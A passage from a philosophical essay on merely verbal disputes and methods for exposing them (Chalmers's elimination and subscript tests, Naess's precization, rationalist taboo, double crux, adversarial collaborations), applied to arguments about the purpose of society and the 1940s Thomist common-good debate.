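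To fill the gap, Miller uses the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's notion of *common ground*. A proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. For Miller, a dispute is merely verbal when one person asserts *p* and the other asserts *q*, both propositions are already common ground, and neither person notices this because they use some part of language differently. Neither person can be trying to argue about language itself. Aidan and Evan both accept both results, but Evan thinks Aidan is trying to state the Hawaiian result and has misspoken.

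Miller argues that language is involved even though the trouble lies in something Aidan didn't say, because what speakers leave unsaid is part of how they use language. Which contest "the election" refers to depends on the surrounding conversation, and that conversation was different at each end of the table.

Jenkins's account of merely verbal disputes covers only sincere disputes, and she treats people who defend a view they don't hold as insincere. Miller counts people as sincere if they accept a claim for the purposes of the conversation, which doesn't require believing it. So on Miller's account, a tutor who defends Hobbes without believing him can have a merely verbal dispute with a student.

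Miller's account seems too narrow in one respect. Suppose Evan has never heard the Alaskan result, so it isn't common ground. The argument would still end just as fast once Aidan said "in Alaska", because Evan has no reason to reject the result. The two people don't need to accept each other's claims already, as long as they have no reason to reject them.

### When an argument is pointless

Taken together, these accounts suggest when two people who are both right are arguing for nothing:

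- each claim is true as an answer to the question that its speaker has in mind;
- the claims are compatible;
- each speaker takes the other's claim to be a rival answer to his or her own question;
- nothing else divides them.

We include compatibility because, in arguments about the ends of society, we seldom know whether a claim is true but can often tell whether two claims could both be true. Strictly, compatibility is redundant, since two true claims can't contradict each other.

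We need to ask separately whether people have misunderstood each other and whether they really disagree. In *The verbal dispute about verbal disputes*, Becker argues that at least two phenomena deserve the name "verbal dispute", which he calls "talking past each other" and "not really disagreeing". Yahya and Nadia, who argued about whether Pluto is a planet, understood each other but did not really disagree. Two other people might talk past each other about one sentence and disagree bitterly about the next.

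### Aristotle's two questions

Book I of the *Politics* describes how cities grow. Households form to meet everyday needs, and villages form when several households want more than that. Several villages become a city when they join into a community that can more or less supply itself. Aristotle says that the city arises for the sake of life but continues for the sake of living well.

Suppose two readers of the book each remember half of that sentence. Ines says the city exists for the sake of life, because people could not feed or defend themselves alone. Tom disagrees and says it exists for the sake of living well, since people who merely survive side by side hardly have a city. If Aristotle is right, both of them are too, because Ines is explaining why cities arose and Tom is explaining why they continue.

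Accepting one of their answers doesn't commit anyone to accepting or rejecting the other. Someone who thinks cities arose from need can hold that they now exist for the good life, or that they have no purpose beyond survival. Someone who agrees with Tom about why cities continue can hold that they arose from need, or that they grew up around shrines. This is easy to miss because "exists for the sake of" can refer to either an origin or a purpose. If Ines had said "arose" and Tom had said "continues", they would have had nothing to argue about.

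Small changes to the story make the argument less pointless. If Ines is wrong about the past, and people first gathered in cities to worship, a historian could correct her. Tom might then feel vindicated, but he would have no reason to, because he hadn't said anything about the past.

Now suppose Ines adds that survival is all the city is for today. She is then answering Tom's question, and her answer conflicts with his. At least one of them is mistaken, so their dispute is substantive and clearer wording won't settle it.

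If Tom notices that Ines is talking about origins, he can say "yes, and now it does more than that", and they won't argue. If she hasn't noticed that they are talking about different things, he can still end the argument by telling her, though he may prefer to try to win it.

The most interesting change to the example gives Ines and Tom something else to disagree about. Suppose Ines thinks a city may tax people only for the purpose that brought them together, so it may build walls but not theatres. Tom thinks it may do whatever helps its people to live well, whatever their ancestors wanted. They still mean different things by the sentence about what the city exists for. But they also disagree about whether the reason for founding a city limits what it may do, and more careful wording would not settle that. Locke, who inferred the limits of the legislature from people's motives for uniting,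 would side with Ines on the principle, though he would include liberty among the purposes. Their dispute is partly verbal, and such disputes are probably common, since people seldom argue about why cities arose unless they think something follows from the answer.

Aristotle holds that a thing's nature is what it is when fully developed, and he uses the growth from household to village to city to argue that the city exists by nature. So a philosopher can use one answer as evidence for another even when the two can be freely combined. The test for whether answers can be freely combined shows only that someone can accept one and reject the other without contradicting himself.

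### Why these arguments last

Aidan and Evan would probably sort out their dispute within a minute. Sanchez (2012), in *On Partly Verbal Disputes*, thinks this is typical. He says thoughtful adults rarely argue for long when they differ only over words, because a few minutes of talk usually reveals it. Partly verbal disputes get stuck because everyone can see a real disagreement, and so nobody looks for the part that is about words. Sanchez offers no data, but Chalmers likewise thinks that many philosophical disagreements are at least partly verbal.

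Sanchez's example is the argument between libertarians, conservatives and progressives over whether employers coerce their workers. People who argue about this may disagree about:

- what "coercion" ordinarily means;
- which kinds of coercion need a special justification;
- whether a particular job is coercive in the ordinary sense, or in some narrower one;
- whether there is anything wrong with the job;
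- whether it is wrong because it is coercive.

People easily confuse whether a workplace rule is coercive with whether it is wrong. Sanchez imagines someone with several attractive offers and enough money to quit who knowingly takes a job where workers need a supervisor's permission to use the bathroom. He thinks it's a stretch to call this coercion. But if the rule serves no real business purpose, we can still criticise it as a pointless intrusion on the worker's dignity and privacy. A critic who assumes that every wrong at work must be a kind of coercion will end up arguing about the definition of coercion instead of how the worker is treated.

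People also have reasons not to give up a disputed word. Most of us think of freedom as good and coercion as bad, so someone who accepts an opponent's definition may fear that the opponent will use those associations against him later. Sanchez thinks there is also a better reason. If people would ordinarily call an arrangement coercive, that is slight evidence that it has features they would object to, and we might lose that evidence by replacing the word with a technical term. He doesn't think the evidence is decisive, since people once took "unchivalrous" seriously as a criticism, and the word went out of fashion when they changed their minds about the values behind it.

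These arguments also last because people assume that others think as they do. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested this on 1,799 Americans, half of whom judged animals and half politicians. Each person got one target from a set of ten, such as a finch, and 36 pairs of the other items, and chose which item in each pair was more similar to the target. For example, they might be asked whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered each question twice, and each time guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

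People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two random people gave the same answer only about half the time. Marti and colleagues then grouped people with similar patterns of answers, using a statistical method that allows for inconsistency and favors fewer groups. They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. On their estimates, the chance that two random people have the same concept is between 14% and 70% for an animal and between 13% and 33% for a politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but not that they are graceful.

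Someone who thinks a finch is more like a whale than a penguin may still point to the same birds as everybody else, so such differences don't show that people mean a dozen different things by "finch". The politicians are a clearer case, because everyone who talks about Joe Biden is talking about the same man, and presumably they differ in what they think of him. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people in the second experiment may also have differed over the feature words, such as "interesting". So we can't tell from their count of concepts how many disputes are verbal.

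Their finding about people's guesses matters more here, and it doesn't depend on any theory of concepts. People tended to guess that about two thirds of others would share their answer, whether hardly anyone did or as many as 80% did. Even when almost nobody agreed with them, most people believed they were in the majority. People probably make the same mistake about which question a conversation is about, though the experiment didn't test this. If they do, Ines will hear Tom's remark as a bad answer to her question before she wonders whether he is answering a different one.

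### Agreeing on a sentence

The same assumption can lead to a verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence but understand it differently, and so miss a disagreement. Koch imagines two prime ministers discussing recent events in a country that belongs to their trading union. One approves of the events and says that they "demand a strong signal from us", meaning economic benefits. The other thinks she disapproves of them, so he takes her to mean sanctions and agrees.

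Koch defines the error from the listener's side. A speaker asserts *p*, but the listener thinks she has asserted *q*. He believes *q* but doesn't believe *p*. In the strong version, which fits the prime ministers, he thinks *p* is false. Speaker and listener needn't both be confused, and the listener can falsely believe that they agree without saying anything.

According to Koch, people in a verbal dispute may share more common ground than they realise, while people in a verbal agreement share less. People who think they disagree usually stop and talk, which gives them a chance to discover the mistake, whereas people who think they agree go ahead and act. In Koch's example, Susan tells Fred that they should meet bi-weekly, meaning every other week. Fred, who wants to meet twice a week, thinks they agree and books the rooms. They discover the mistake when Susan doesn't turn up. Koch doesn't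 claim that verbal agreements do more harm overall, which would depend on how often each kind of mistake happens.

Koch suspects that philosophers make this mistake too. In a survey, 70.9% of 1,041 philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that conceptual analysis is the most useful or important philosophical method. But some of them think that conceptual analysis uses intuitions about cases to reveal our ordinary concepts, while others think that it uses arguments to study things such as knowledge and freedom, not concepts. Koch adds that philosophers with different theories of conceptual analysis don't always agree merely verbally, because they may both mean "whatever conceptual analysis turns out to be".

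People have plenty of chances to agree in this way about the ends of society. Our two councillors could both vote for a motion that the town should serve the common good, while she was thinking of the lights and he was thinking of the pool. They might not learn that they disagreed until somebody drew up the budget.

### Hidden disagreement in meetings

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, tried to detect verbal agreements and other disagreements that people don't notice. By "alignment" they mean agreement between people in a conversation. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging it, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old programming library called Torch, but the engineer spends a week preparing to work with its modern successor, PyTorch.

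The transcript of such a conversation shows no sign of disagreement, so the researchers have a language model read it and write multiple-choice questions about what the participants agreed on. Each participant answers the questions alone. If two people choose different options, they may have a disagreement they hadn't noticed.

To measure how well this works, Liu and colleagues needed conversations whose hidden disagreements they already knew, so they had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 write them. The model invented two coworkers with private goals and unstated assumptions, and planted several disagreements between them. At least one disagreement in each conversation had to be definitional, meaning that the two used the same term for different things. The model then wrote a meeting in which the coworkers never openly discussed these disagreements. In a second pass, it scored the conversations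 and rejected weak ones. This produced 1,200 conversations for training, 120 for validation and 300 for testing.

They also studied 18 real working meetings, most of them about research or software, with 43 participants. Three models each wrote a set of questions, and participants answered them without knowing which model wrote each one. When answers differed, participants judged whether the question had exposed a genuine disagreement they hadn't already discussed. They confirmed 116 such disagreements. The table compares the planted disagreements in the test conversations with the confirmed ones from the meetings.

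| Type | What the people differ over | Test conversations | Real meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional | what a term means | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Referential | which particular thing they are talking about | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| Criterial | what counts as achieving a shared goal | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Scopal | what a task includes | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Presuppositional | what everyone already knows or has decided | 4.8% | 7.8% |
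| Procedural | how to do something they agree to do | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Other | | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The 24.2% in the test conversations mostly reflects how the researchers built them. Two PhD students checked a sample of 60 conversations containing 240 planted disagreements, or four in each, so a rule requiring one definitional disagreement per conversation would by itself make about a quarter of them definitional. The share in real meetings is more informative, though it comes from a small sample and counts some disagreements more than once. The three models often found the same ones, and merging the duplicates reduced the 116 cases to 87. Still, fewer than one in five concerned the meaning of a term. In the largest group, people shared a goal but would have judged success by different standards, as two people might who both want the town to be safe.

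The models found many of the planted disagreements but missed many more. Liu and colleagues scored them from 0 to 100, based on how many of a model's questions exposed a real disagreement and how many of the planted ones it found. GPT-5.4 scored 32.2 when asked to list the hidden disagreements and 49.5 when it wrote questions for the participants, the best result among the nine existing models they tested. A much smaller model they trained for the task scored 51.8, which was not a statistically significant difference from GPT-5.4. But in the real meetings, the trained model found an average of 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4.

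Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model could find hidden disagreements just by looking for ambiguous words. GPT-5.4 scored 2.2 when it wrote questions about the phrases with the most dictionary senses, and 9.7 when it chose the ambiguous expressions itself. They conclude that finding hidden disagreements takes more than spotting ambiguity. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.9 when it started from ambiguous expressions, nearly as much as the 43.0 it scored without that restriction. GPT-5.4 had picked out almost as many of the right expressions as Gemini, but it often wrote answer options so broad that both people could choose the same one. Ambiguous words may therefore be a reasonable place to start looking, if the questions separate what the two people mean.

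Liu and colleagues gave three of the models each participant's goals, assumptions and unspoken thoughts, and all three did far better. GPT-5.4's score rose from 49.5 to 84.4. In a real meeting nobody has that information in advance, so people have to ask each other what they meant.

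## How to find out what a dispute is about

James settled the squirrel argument by spotting two senses of "going round" and describing each. That is harder when nobody can define the disputed word, and few people who argue about the ends of society could define "good" or "purpose". Chalmers adds that finding out what a community means by a word can take a lot of research. He therefore recommends a method that works without definitions, in which the people arguing stop using the word and see whether they can still say what they disagree about.

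### The method of elimination

Suppose two people disagree over a sentence S, and we suspect that the trouble comes from a word T in it. Chalmers proposes three steps:

1. They stop using T.
2. They look for a sentence S′ that doesn't contain T, such that they disagree about S′, their disagreement about S′ is not itself verbal, and it is part of their dispute over S.
3. If they find one, they disagree about more than words, either in the dispute over S itself or in something close to it. If they can't find one, the dispute is wholly verbal, unless they have run out of words for stating it.

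Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can give up the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. Yahya and Nadia disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, but they agree about its size and orbit, so they may have nothing left to argue about once they give up the word "planet". In the slides *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers bans mentioning the word as well as using it. Otherwise Yahya and Nadia could go on arguing about what "planet" ought to mean and mistake that for a disagreement about Pluto.

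If the two sides' disagreement over S′ is plainly not verbal, they can argue about S′ instead, which usually makes the debate clearer. If it looks as if it might be verbal too, they repeat the procedure on the suspicious word in S′. For example, two people who have stopped using the term "free will" may find that they disagree about moral responsibility, and then have to stop using "moral responsibility" to check whether that disagreement is verbal. Banning obvious synonyms from the start saves time, although people sometimes disagree about which words are synonyms. If the two sides agree about everything they can state without the banned words, they can drop the subject, or argue openly about the word if they care about it.

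The exception in step 3 covers what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had "tall" as its only descriptive word, its speakers could have a real disagreement about somebody's height, but they couldn't state it without that word. The same would happen with moral disagreements in a language whose only moral word was "good". Chalmers thinks that even English speakers run out of words for a few very basic concepts, and he calls the substantive disputes that remain bedrock disputes. People who can't restate their dispute therefore have to decide on other grounds whether it was verbal.

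The method is also useful when a dispute is not verbal, or when there is no dispute at all. A politician who has to explain her plans without the word "freedom" will probably have to say what she wants to do.

### When one dispute is part of another

Two people who disagree about whether Simpson was a murderer may also disagree about whether he was a great footballer, but the second disagreement isn't part of the first. Step 2 needs a way to tell which disagreements are part of the original dispute. S′ doesn't have to be a paraphrase of S. A dispute over "he slashed her neck" can be part of a dispute over "he is a murderer", though nobody thinks the two sentences mean the same. Chalmers wants to say that a dispute over S′ is part of a dispute over S when people disagree about S partly because they disagree about S′. Here, as in his definition of a verbal dispute, "because" has to mean more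 than that one disagreement caused the other.

Since that is hard to check, he also offers a rougher test with two conditions. If the two people came to agree that S′ is true, they would, if reasonable, agree that S is true. And if they came to agree that S′ is false, they would agree that S is false.

This test lets in some disputes it shouldn't. Yahya and Nadia may disagree about whether we should respect traditions in astronomy. If they settled that, they would agree about Pluto, but only because they would then agree on how to use "planet". So Chalmers excludes any dispute that affects S only through a dispute about the word.

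Chalmers describes a stranger exception in a footnote. In the earlier example, one councillor calls a town safe if it has little crime, while his colleague also wants people to enjoy an evening walk. When they agreed about the crime and the walks, their dispute was wholly verbal. But suppose they disagree about whether the street lights work. If she learned that they did, she would conclude that people go out in the evening, and would call the town safe, as he does. If he learned that they didn't, he would conclude that crime is high, and would agree with her that the town is unsafe. The dispute about the lights passes the test, although it isn't why they disagree about "safe". Chalmers expects such cases to be uncommon, and they do little harm, because the councillors end up discussing something they really disagree about.

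Because of these exceptions, he calls the method a heuristic, or rule of thumb, rather than a definition of a verbal dispute. As a definition it would be circular, since step 2 requires people to recognise a disagreement that isn't verbal. We use it to judge unclear cases by finding clear ones inside them.

### The subscript test

Chalmers has a quicker version for questions of the form "What is X?". When two people define X differently, they give up the word X, use X1 for the first person's definition and X2 for the other's, and ask whether they still disagree about anything involving X1 or X2.

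Suppose two people disagree about what freedom is. One defines it as the ability to do what one wants (freedom1), and the other as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom2). They may still disagree about whether people need freedom2 to be morally responsible, or whether freedom1 is the kind we truly value. If so, they now have a better question to argue about. But they may agree that freedom1 gives people a weak sort of moral responsibility and some value, and that freedom2 would be worth more if anyone had it. In that case, their original dispute was merely verbal.

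The test also works on disputes between specialists. Some philosophers say a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it, and others say it is justified if a reliable method produced it. Chalmers thinks some of them could agree that justified1 beliefs are associated with having good reasons, and justified2 beliefs with getting things right. Both groups could then study both kinds of belief.

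People need definitions to use subscripts, so the test wouldn't have helped Ishmael and Linnaeus with "fish", although they could still have used elimination. A dispute among more than two people may need more than two subscripts. *On Ambiguity* (2026), a paper about the word "fraction", proposes listing the possible meanings of an ambiguous term *t* as *t1*, *t2*, ..., *tk*, and then examining how a discussion changes when people replace *t* with items from the list. Because the list starts from the word rather than from two people's definitions, it can include a meaning that neither of them had considered. The paper also accepts that ambiguity can be harmless, such as when the meanings are similar or the context makes clear which one matters.

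### Protection and flourishing

Ruth says that society exists to protect its members. Felix disagrees and says it exists to help them flourish. Another pair, Clara and Hugo, have the same exchange, with Clara on Ruth's side and Hugo on Felix's. To find out what each pair is arguing about, we ask all four to stop using "exists to", "purpose" and "end", along with similar terms such as "aim", "function" and "what society is for". We also ask them to say "the state" when they mean the state.

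People can easily bring the banned idea back by accident. Felix suggests the sentence "A safe but lonely society has failed." But a thing can fail only if it was supposed to do something, so "failed" must be banned too. He can say instead that the state ought to spend money to make people less lonely.

Here are some sentences that avoid the banned words, with the answers the four people give.

| Sentence | Ruth | Felix | Clara | Hugo |
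|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state may tax people to pay for police and courts. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The state may tax people to pay for concerts that make nobody safer. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The state may force parents to send their children to school. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The state may fine an adult for wasting his talents, if he harms nobody else. | no | no | no | yes |
| Someone who obeys the law and pays her taxes may otherwise live as she pleases. | yes | yes | yes | no |
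| People may disobey a state that leaves them at the mercy of armed gangs. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| People may disobey a state that keeps them safe but does nothing else for them. | no | no | no | no |

Ruth and Felix agree about every sentence once we separate two senses of "exists". When we ask what they meant, Ruth explains that a state exists to do whatever it must do to keep its claim on people's obedience. Felix explains that a state exists to do whatever it ought to do for its people. We can call these exists1 and exists2. Both think that the state exists1 to protect people, that it does not exist1 to help them flourish, and that it exists2 to do both. Felix rejected Ruth's sentence because he thought she meant that the state ought only to protect people, which she doesn't believe.

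That verdict depends on the list. If we added "The state may cut the police budget to keep the concerts going", Felix might say yes and Ruth no, which would show that they really disagree about priorities. Failing to find a disagreement is good evidence that a dispute is verbal only if people have looked hard for one, preferably in cases where the disputants have to give something up.

Clara and Hugo differ over the concerts, the wasted talents and the person who lives as she pleases. To test whether these differences are part of their original dispute, we can use a more general sentence: "The state may force people to do things, or to pay for things, that make lives better but no safer." If Clara accepted it, she would have little reason to reject what Hugo said about society, and if Hugo rejected it, he would have little left to defend. So their dispute is substantive, whatever else they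 mean by "exists to". The sentence about concerts is a weaker test, because Clara might change her mind about one kind of spending without changing her mind about society.

Clara and Hugo agree about schools, but for different reasons. Clara thinks a child who can't read will be easy to cheat, and Hugo thinks reading is part of a good life. Asking whether the state may force children to learn music would bring out the difference. So even when two sides accept the same sentences, they may mean different things by them or accept them for different reasons. A reader can check for both in the list of shared propositions that the philosopher Yves Simon drew up in the 1940s for the dispute over the common good.

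Every sentence in the table contains "may". If Clara and Hugo stopped using "may", "ought" and related words, they could still describe who pays for concerts and who goes to them, and they would probably agree. Their agreement wouldn't show that they had been arguing about words, because they would have lost the words they needed to express their disagreement.

### Rewording the claim

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess was working on the same problem by the 1930s. He and his colleagues in Oslo used questionnaires to find out which expressions people treat as meaning the same. His main tool was *precization*, which means replacing a sentence with one that has fewer reasonable interpretations, all of which were also interpretations of the original. "People may disobey a state that does not protect them" is one precization of Ruth's sentence, and "The state ought to protect people and do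 nothing else" is another. "The state ought to protect people by hiring more police" is not a precization, because it adds a claim about means. Naess did not think that any sentence is perfectly precise, so people can stop once they have ruled out the interpretations causing trouble.

Precization can show that people disagree even when they don't know it. Naess (2005), in *Misinterpretation and pseudoagreement*, describes a speaker who tries to convey a claim with a sentence and a listener who says "yes" or nods. To find out whether they agree, we can offer each of them several precizations of the sentence and ask which ones they accept. Elimination could also reveal hidden disagreement, but people seldom think of banning a word when nobody is arguing.

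However, people may not know which precization they meant. Naess used the term "depth of intention" for how finely a speaker had distinguished the possible meanings of her own words. Ruth may never have considered whether she was talking about obedience or about what states ought to do. If we ask her to choose, she will tell us what she thinks now, which may not be what she was arguing for a minute earlier.

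Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *Taboo Your Words* recommends a method much closer to elimination. The name comes from a party game in which players must get a partner to guess a word without saying it or five related words. Yudkowsky would describe baseball as a conflict in which people use "a long wooden cylinder to whack a thrown spheroid". In his main example, Albert says that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound and Barry says that it doesn't. Without the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, Barry says that nobody hears anything, and they no longer disagree.

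He also gives a case where a shared word hides a conflict. Albert and Barry both call Socrates "human", but one of them uses the word for beings that die after drinking hemlock and the other for beings that don't. They expect different things to happen to Socrates, but might not notice their disagreement as long as they both use the word.

Yudkowsky's rules are stricter than Chalmers's. He tells people not to invent a new word for the banned one, which rules out subscripts, and to describe things they could observe and the mechanisms behind them. LessWrong's short entry on *Rationalist Taboo* compares the technique to what philosophers call unpacking, which means expanding a doubtful term into its parts rather than swapping it for a synonym.

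The stricter rules help with trees and hemlock, but they can hide a moral disagreement. Clara and Hugo might predict the same concerts, taxes and audiences and still disagree about whether the state may collect the taxes. For disputes about free will, Yudkowsky would ban "responsible" along with "choose" and "decide", but Chalmers thinks some of those disputes are about moral responsibility. An opponent who can't explain what he means without a certain word may be confused, or he may be using a word that nobody can replace, just as most of us couldn't explain red to a blind person.

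### Asking the other person

A simpler method is to have each person restate the other's view until the other accepts the restatement. If Felix had tried this, he would have said, "You think the state should only protect people," and Ruth would have corrected him. Restating helps catch people who are talking past each other, but it doesn't help with Yahya and Nadia, who could each describe the other's view of Pluto accurately. It can also falsely reassure people, because Felix can repeat Ruth's sentence word for word and still understand it in his own way. He would do better to restate it without her key terms.

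Double crux adds a search for what would change both people's minds. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught the technique at its workshops, describes two people who disagree about a claim, A. They look for a second claim, B, that one of them believes along with A and the other rejects along with A. Each would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. In CFAR's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

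These conditions are almost the same as Chalmers's rough test for when one dispute is part of another. But people looking for a double crux want to settle A, so B may be evidence that has little to do with what A means. They can also use the disputed word in stating B. CFAR therefore tells people to clarify their terms first, use numbers, and talk about what they could observe instead of what is good or bad. It says disagreements often dissolve at this stage, and counts that as success.

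The advice about observable things works better for the dispute over school uniforms than for Clara and Hugo's. If Clara rejects the concert tax because she thinks private donors would pay for the concerts, she and Hugo can look at what donors do. If she rejects it because she thinks nobody may take her money for someone else's pleasure, no fact about concerts will be a crux for her. CFAR also lists as a prerequisite the belief that almost every well-defined question has a true answer. People who doubt that questions about the ends of society have true answers may not see what they are supposed to find.

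The evidence that double crux works is thin. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien calls the account preliminary and says the technique has not yet been formally studied. Dan, a CFAR staff member, posted figures from its workshops, where pairs practised for about 20 minutes on something they disagreed about. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux. On average, they rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 out of 10. The average was 8.08 among those who had found a double crux and 7.56 among those who hadn't, so most of the value didn't depend on finding one. There was no control group, and people who attend a workshop on reasoning probably enjoy such conversations anyway.

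*Testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques* is a plan for a randomised trial that would provide the missing comparison. Participants give probabilities for the answers to questions, and the researcher pairs people who disagree. Some pairs get no advice, some get general advice about having useful conversations, and some learn double crux. Everyone then gives new probabilities, and the researcher measures how much closer the pairs have moved to each other and to the right answer. Going from 20% to 50% on the right answer, for example, counts as two bits of evidence, because the odds go from 1 to 4 to even. Comparing double crux with general advice would show whether the technique does more than encourage people to be polite and curious. The plan calls for at least 30 people in each group and has no results yet. Since the questions need known answers, a good result wouldn't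 show that double crux helps people who disagree about values.

### Putting opponents to work together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study or write a paper together. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of 15 such teams at a computational neuroscience conference. Many teams found that at least part of their controversy came from different understandings of terms such as "representation" and "generalization". Sometimes the difference was a translation problem, and some controversies largely disappeared once the teams aligned their vocabulary. But pure translation problems seemed to be "the rarer cases". Other teams could make progress only by splitting the key term into several more precise ones, which resolved part of the disagreement in some cases and none in others.

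This is the organisers' impression, and they don't give a count. They also chose teams whose controversies were clear enough to work on, which may have excluded the most confused disputes. Still, their impression suggests that two subscripts will often be too few. A team may need to replace "representation" with four or five terms before anyone can say what the disagreement is about.

Bowes and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, had to do something similar with the word "rigid". Psychologists disagree about whether people on the political right hold their beliefs more rigidly than others, or whether people at both extremes do. The collaborators defined rigidity as changing one's beliefs less in line with the evidence, and tested the rival hypotheses in two preregistered American studies with 6,181 participants in total. Both camps can measure rigidity in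 this sense, but the results don't show who is more rigid if the word means "attached to rules".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a dispute that persisted through an eight-week project. In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. It defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80. Both groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

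If a gap remains after good summaries, misunderstanding can't explain much of it. The participants also looked for cruxes among forecasting questions, most of which would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair. The questions that mattered most to each group were mostly different, so good double cruxes were scarce.

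But the two groups' answers were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years. The median probability was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong, and how badly. A debate about whether AI "threatens humanity" would have hidden this. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the participants would have learned as much from eight weeks of ordinary conversation.

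### Comparing arguments on paper

Most people who disagree about the ends of society will never collaborate, and many are dead. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tried to diagnose disagreements from transcripts alone. They used several language models to split what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises, and to classify each premise as a definition, current fact, forecast, causal claim or evaluation. The models then compared guests who had reached opposite conclusions, including guests who had never met, and separated root differences from those that would disappear if a root difference were settled.

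In the debate over whether AI could destroy humanity, only about 3% of the differences concerned definitions, and most concerned forecasts and causes. Definitions and values mattered more in the debate about AI and human relationships, where guests disagreed about what counts as genuine human connection. How much of a debate is verbal evidently depends on the topic, and arguments about living well seem more like the debate about relationships.

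The models also checked whether one person could hold two apparently opposed conclusions. On existential risk, 82% of the pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions were incompatible. On relationships, only 25.7% (265 of 1,030) were, so in the other three quarters an optimist and a pessimist could in principle both be right.

This method could miss hidden verbal disputes. Speakers left 39.7% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones, and the models had to infer the unstated ones by assuming that the speakers were coherent. Two human coders checked a sample of 30 speakers, but nobody could ask the guests what they had meant, so the 3% may be too low.

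### "But which one is really X?"

Ruth and Felix might accept all of this and still feel dissatisfied. They agree that the state exists1 to protect people and exists2 to help them flourish. But Ruth says they haven't settled which of these society *really* exists for.

Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what this further question could be. Ruth might be asking which sense best fits how English speakers use "exists to", which is a question for a linguist. She might be asking which sense best fits the concept that she and Felix ordinarily think with, which is a question for a psychologist. Answering either question would reveal nothing new about the state or what it ought to do.

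Someone might object that Ruth's question is about society, not words, and that knowing the truth is valuable in itself. Chalmers answers that the value lies in knowing about exists1, exists2 and the meanings of the words. He thinks it would be "fetishistic" to care about a further truth once we know these. He compares two questions that are normally pointless but could come to matter. If somebody offered a prize for saying correctly whether the man goes round the squirrel, we could win it by finding out how people use "go round". If an asteroid's path depended on the exact position of one particle, studying how people use words would not tell us whether the asteroid was going to hit us.

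The method of elimination can handle Sassarini's apparent counterexample of Hesperus and Phosphorus. Astronomers learned something important when they found out that the two were the same planet, and we can state it without using either name. They learned that the bright object in the evening sky is the one people see in the morning. Her fisherman and biologist may also have something left to discuss when they give up "fish", such as whether common descent is the best basis for classifying animals. If they agree about that as well, it is hard to say what they are still trying to find out.

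Chalmers suggests asking what we want X to do, and then what can do it, instead of asking what X is. People have wanted the end of society to explain why societies form, to set limits on coercion and to give governments something to aim at. Safety might best explain why societies form while flourishing might be the best aim for governments, in which case we wouldn't need to choose one of them as *the* end. Chalmers admits that disputes about these roles can also be verbal, in which case people have to repeat the procedure.

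His reply doesn't work for every word. He thinks some words are so basic that "which is really X?" remains a real question even when people agree about everything they can say without X, and the moral "ought" is probably one of them. Clara and Hugo could define may1 as "may, for the sake of safety" and may2 as "may, for the sake of a good life", and agree about which taxes fall under each, but they would still want to know which of those taxes the state may collect.

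## The common good dispute of 1943 to 1947

Some philosophers who have died left enough books and letters for us to try restating their disputes without the disputed word. Between 1943 and 1947, a small group of Catholic philosophers in North America argued about whether the person exists for the good of the community or the community for the good of the person. In *The Person and the Common Good* (1947), Jacques Maritain asked, "Does the parish exist for the parishioner or the parishioner for the parish?" He thought that each answer must contain some truth. A parish needs people who will mend the roof when they would rather stay at home, but it would be strange to say that parishioners live in order to keep a parish going.

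The dispute is a good test because its participants had so much in common. All were Thomists, followers of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. They believed in the same God, opposed the same dictators and quoted the same Latin sentences, but they still could not agree on which of them held opposing views.

### Individual and person

Maritain, a French philosopher who spent the war in America, was the most prominent Catholic thinker of his day. Since 1925 he had distinguished the *individual* from the *person*, and he held that every human being is both. We are individuals because we are material members of a species, each one part of a network of physical and historical forces. We are also persons because each of us is a spirit who thinks and chooses freely, and is therefore a whole in his own right.

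This allowed Maritain to say yes to both halves of the parish question. In a passage quoted in Ralph McInerny's *Art and Prudence* (1988), Maritain says that the citizen, as an individual, exists for his city and may have to die for it in a just war, but that the city exists for him as a person whose destiny is God, to help him grow morally and spiritually.

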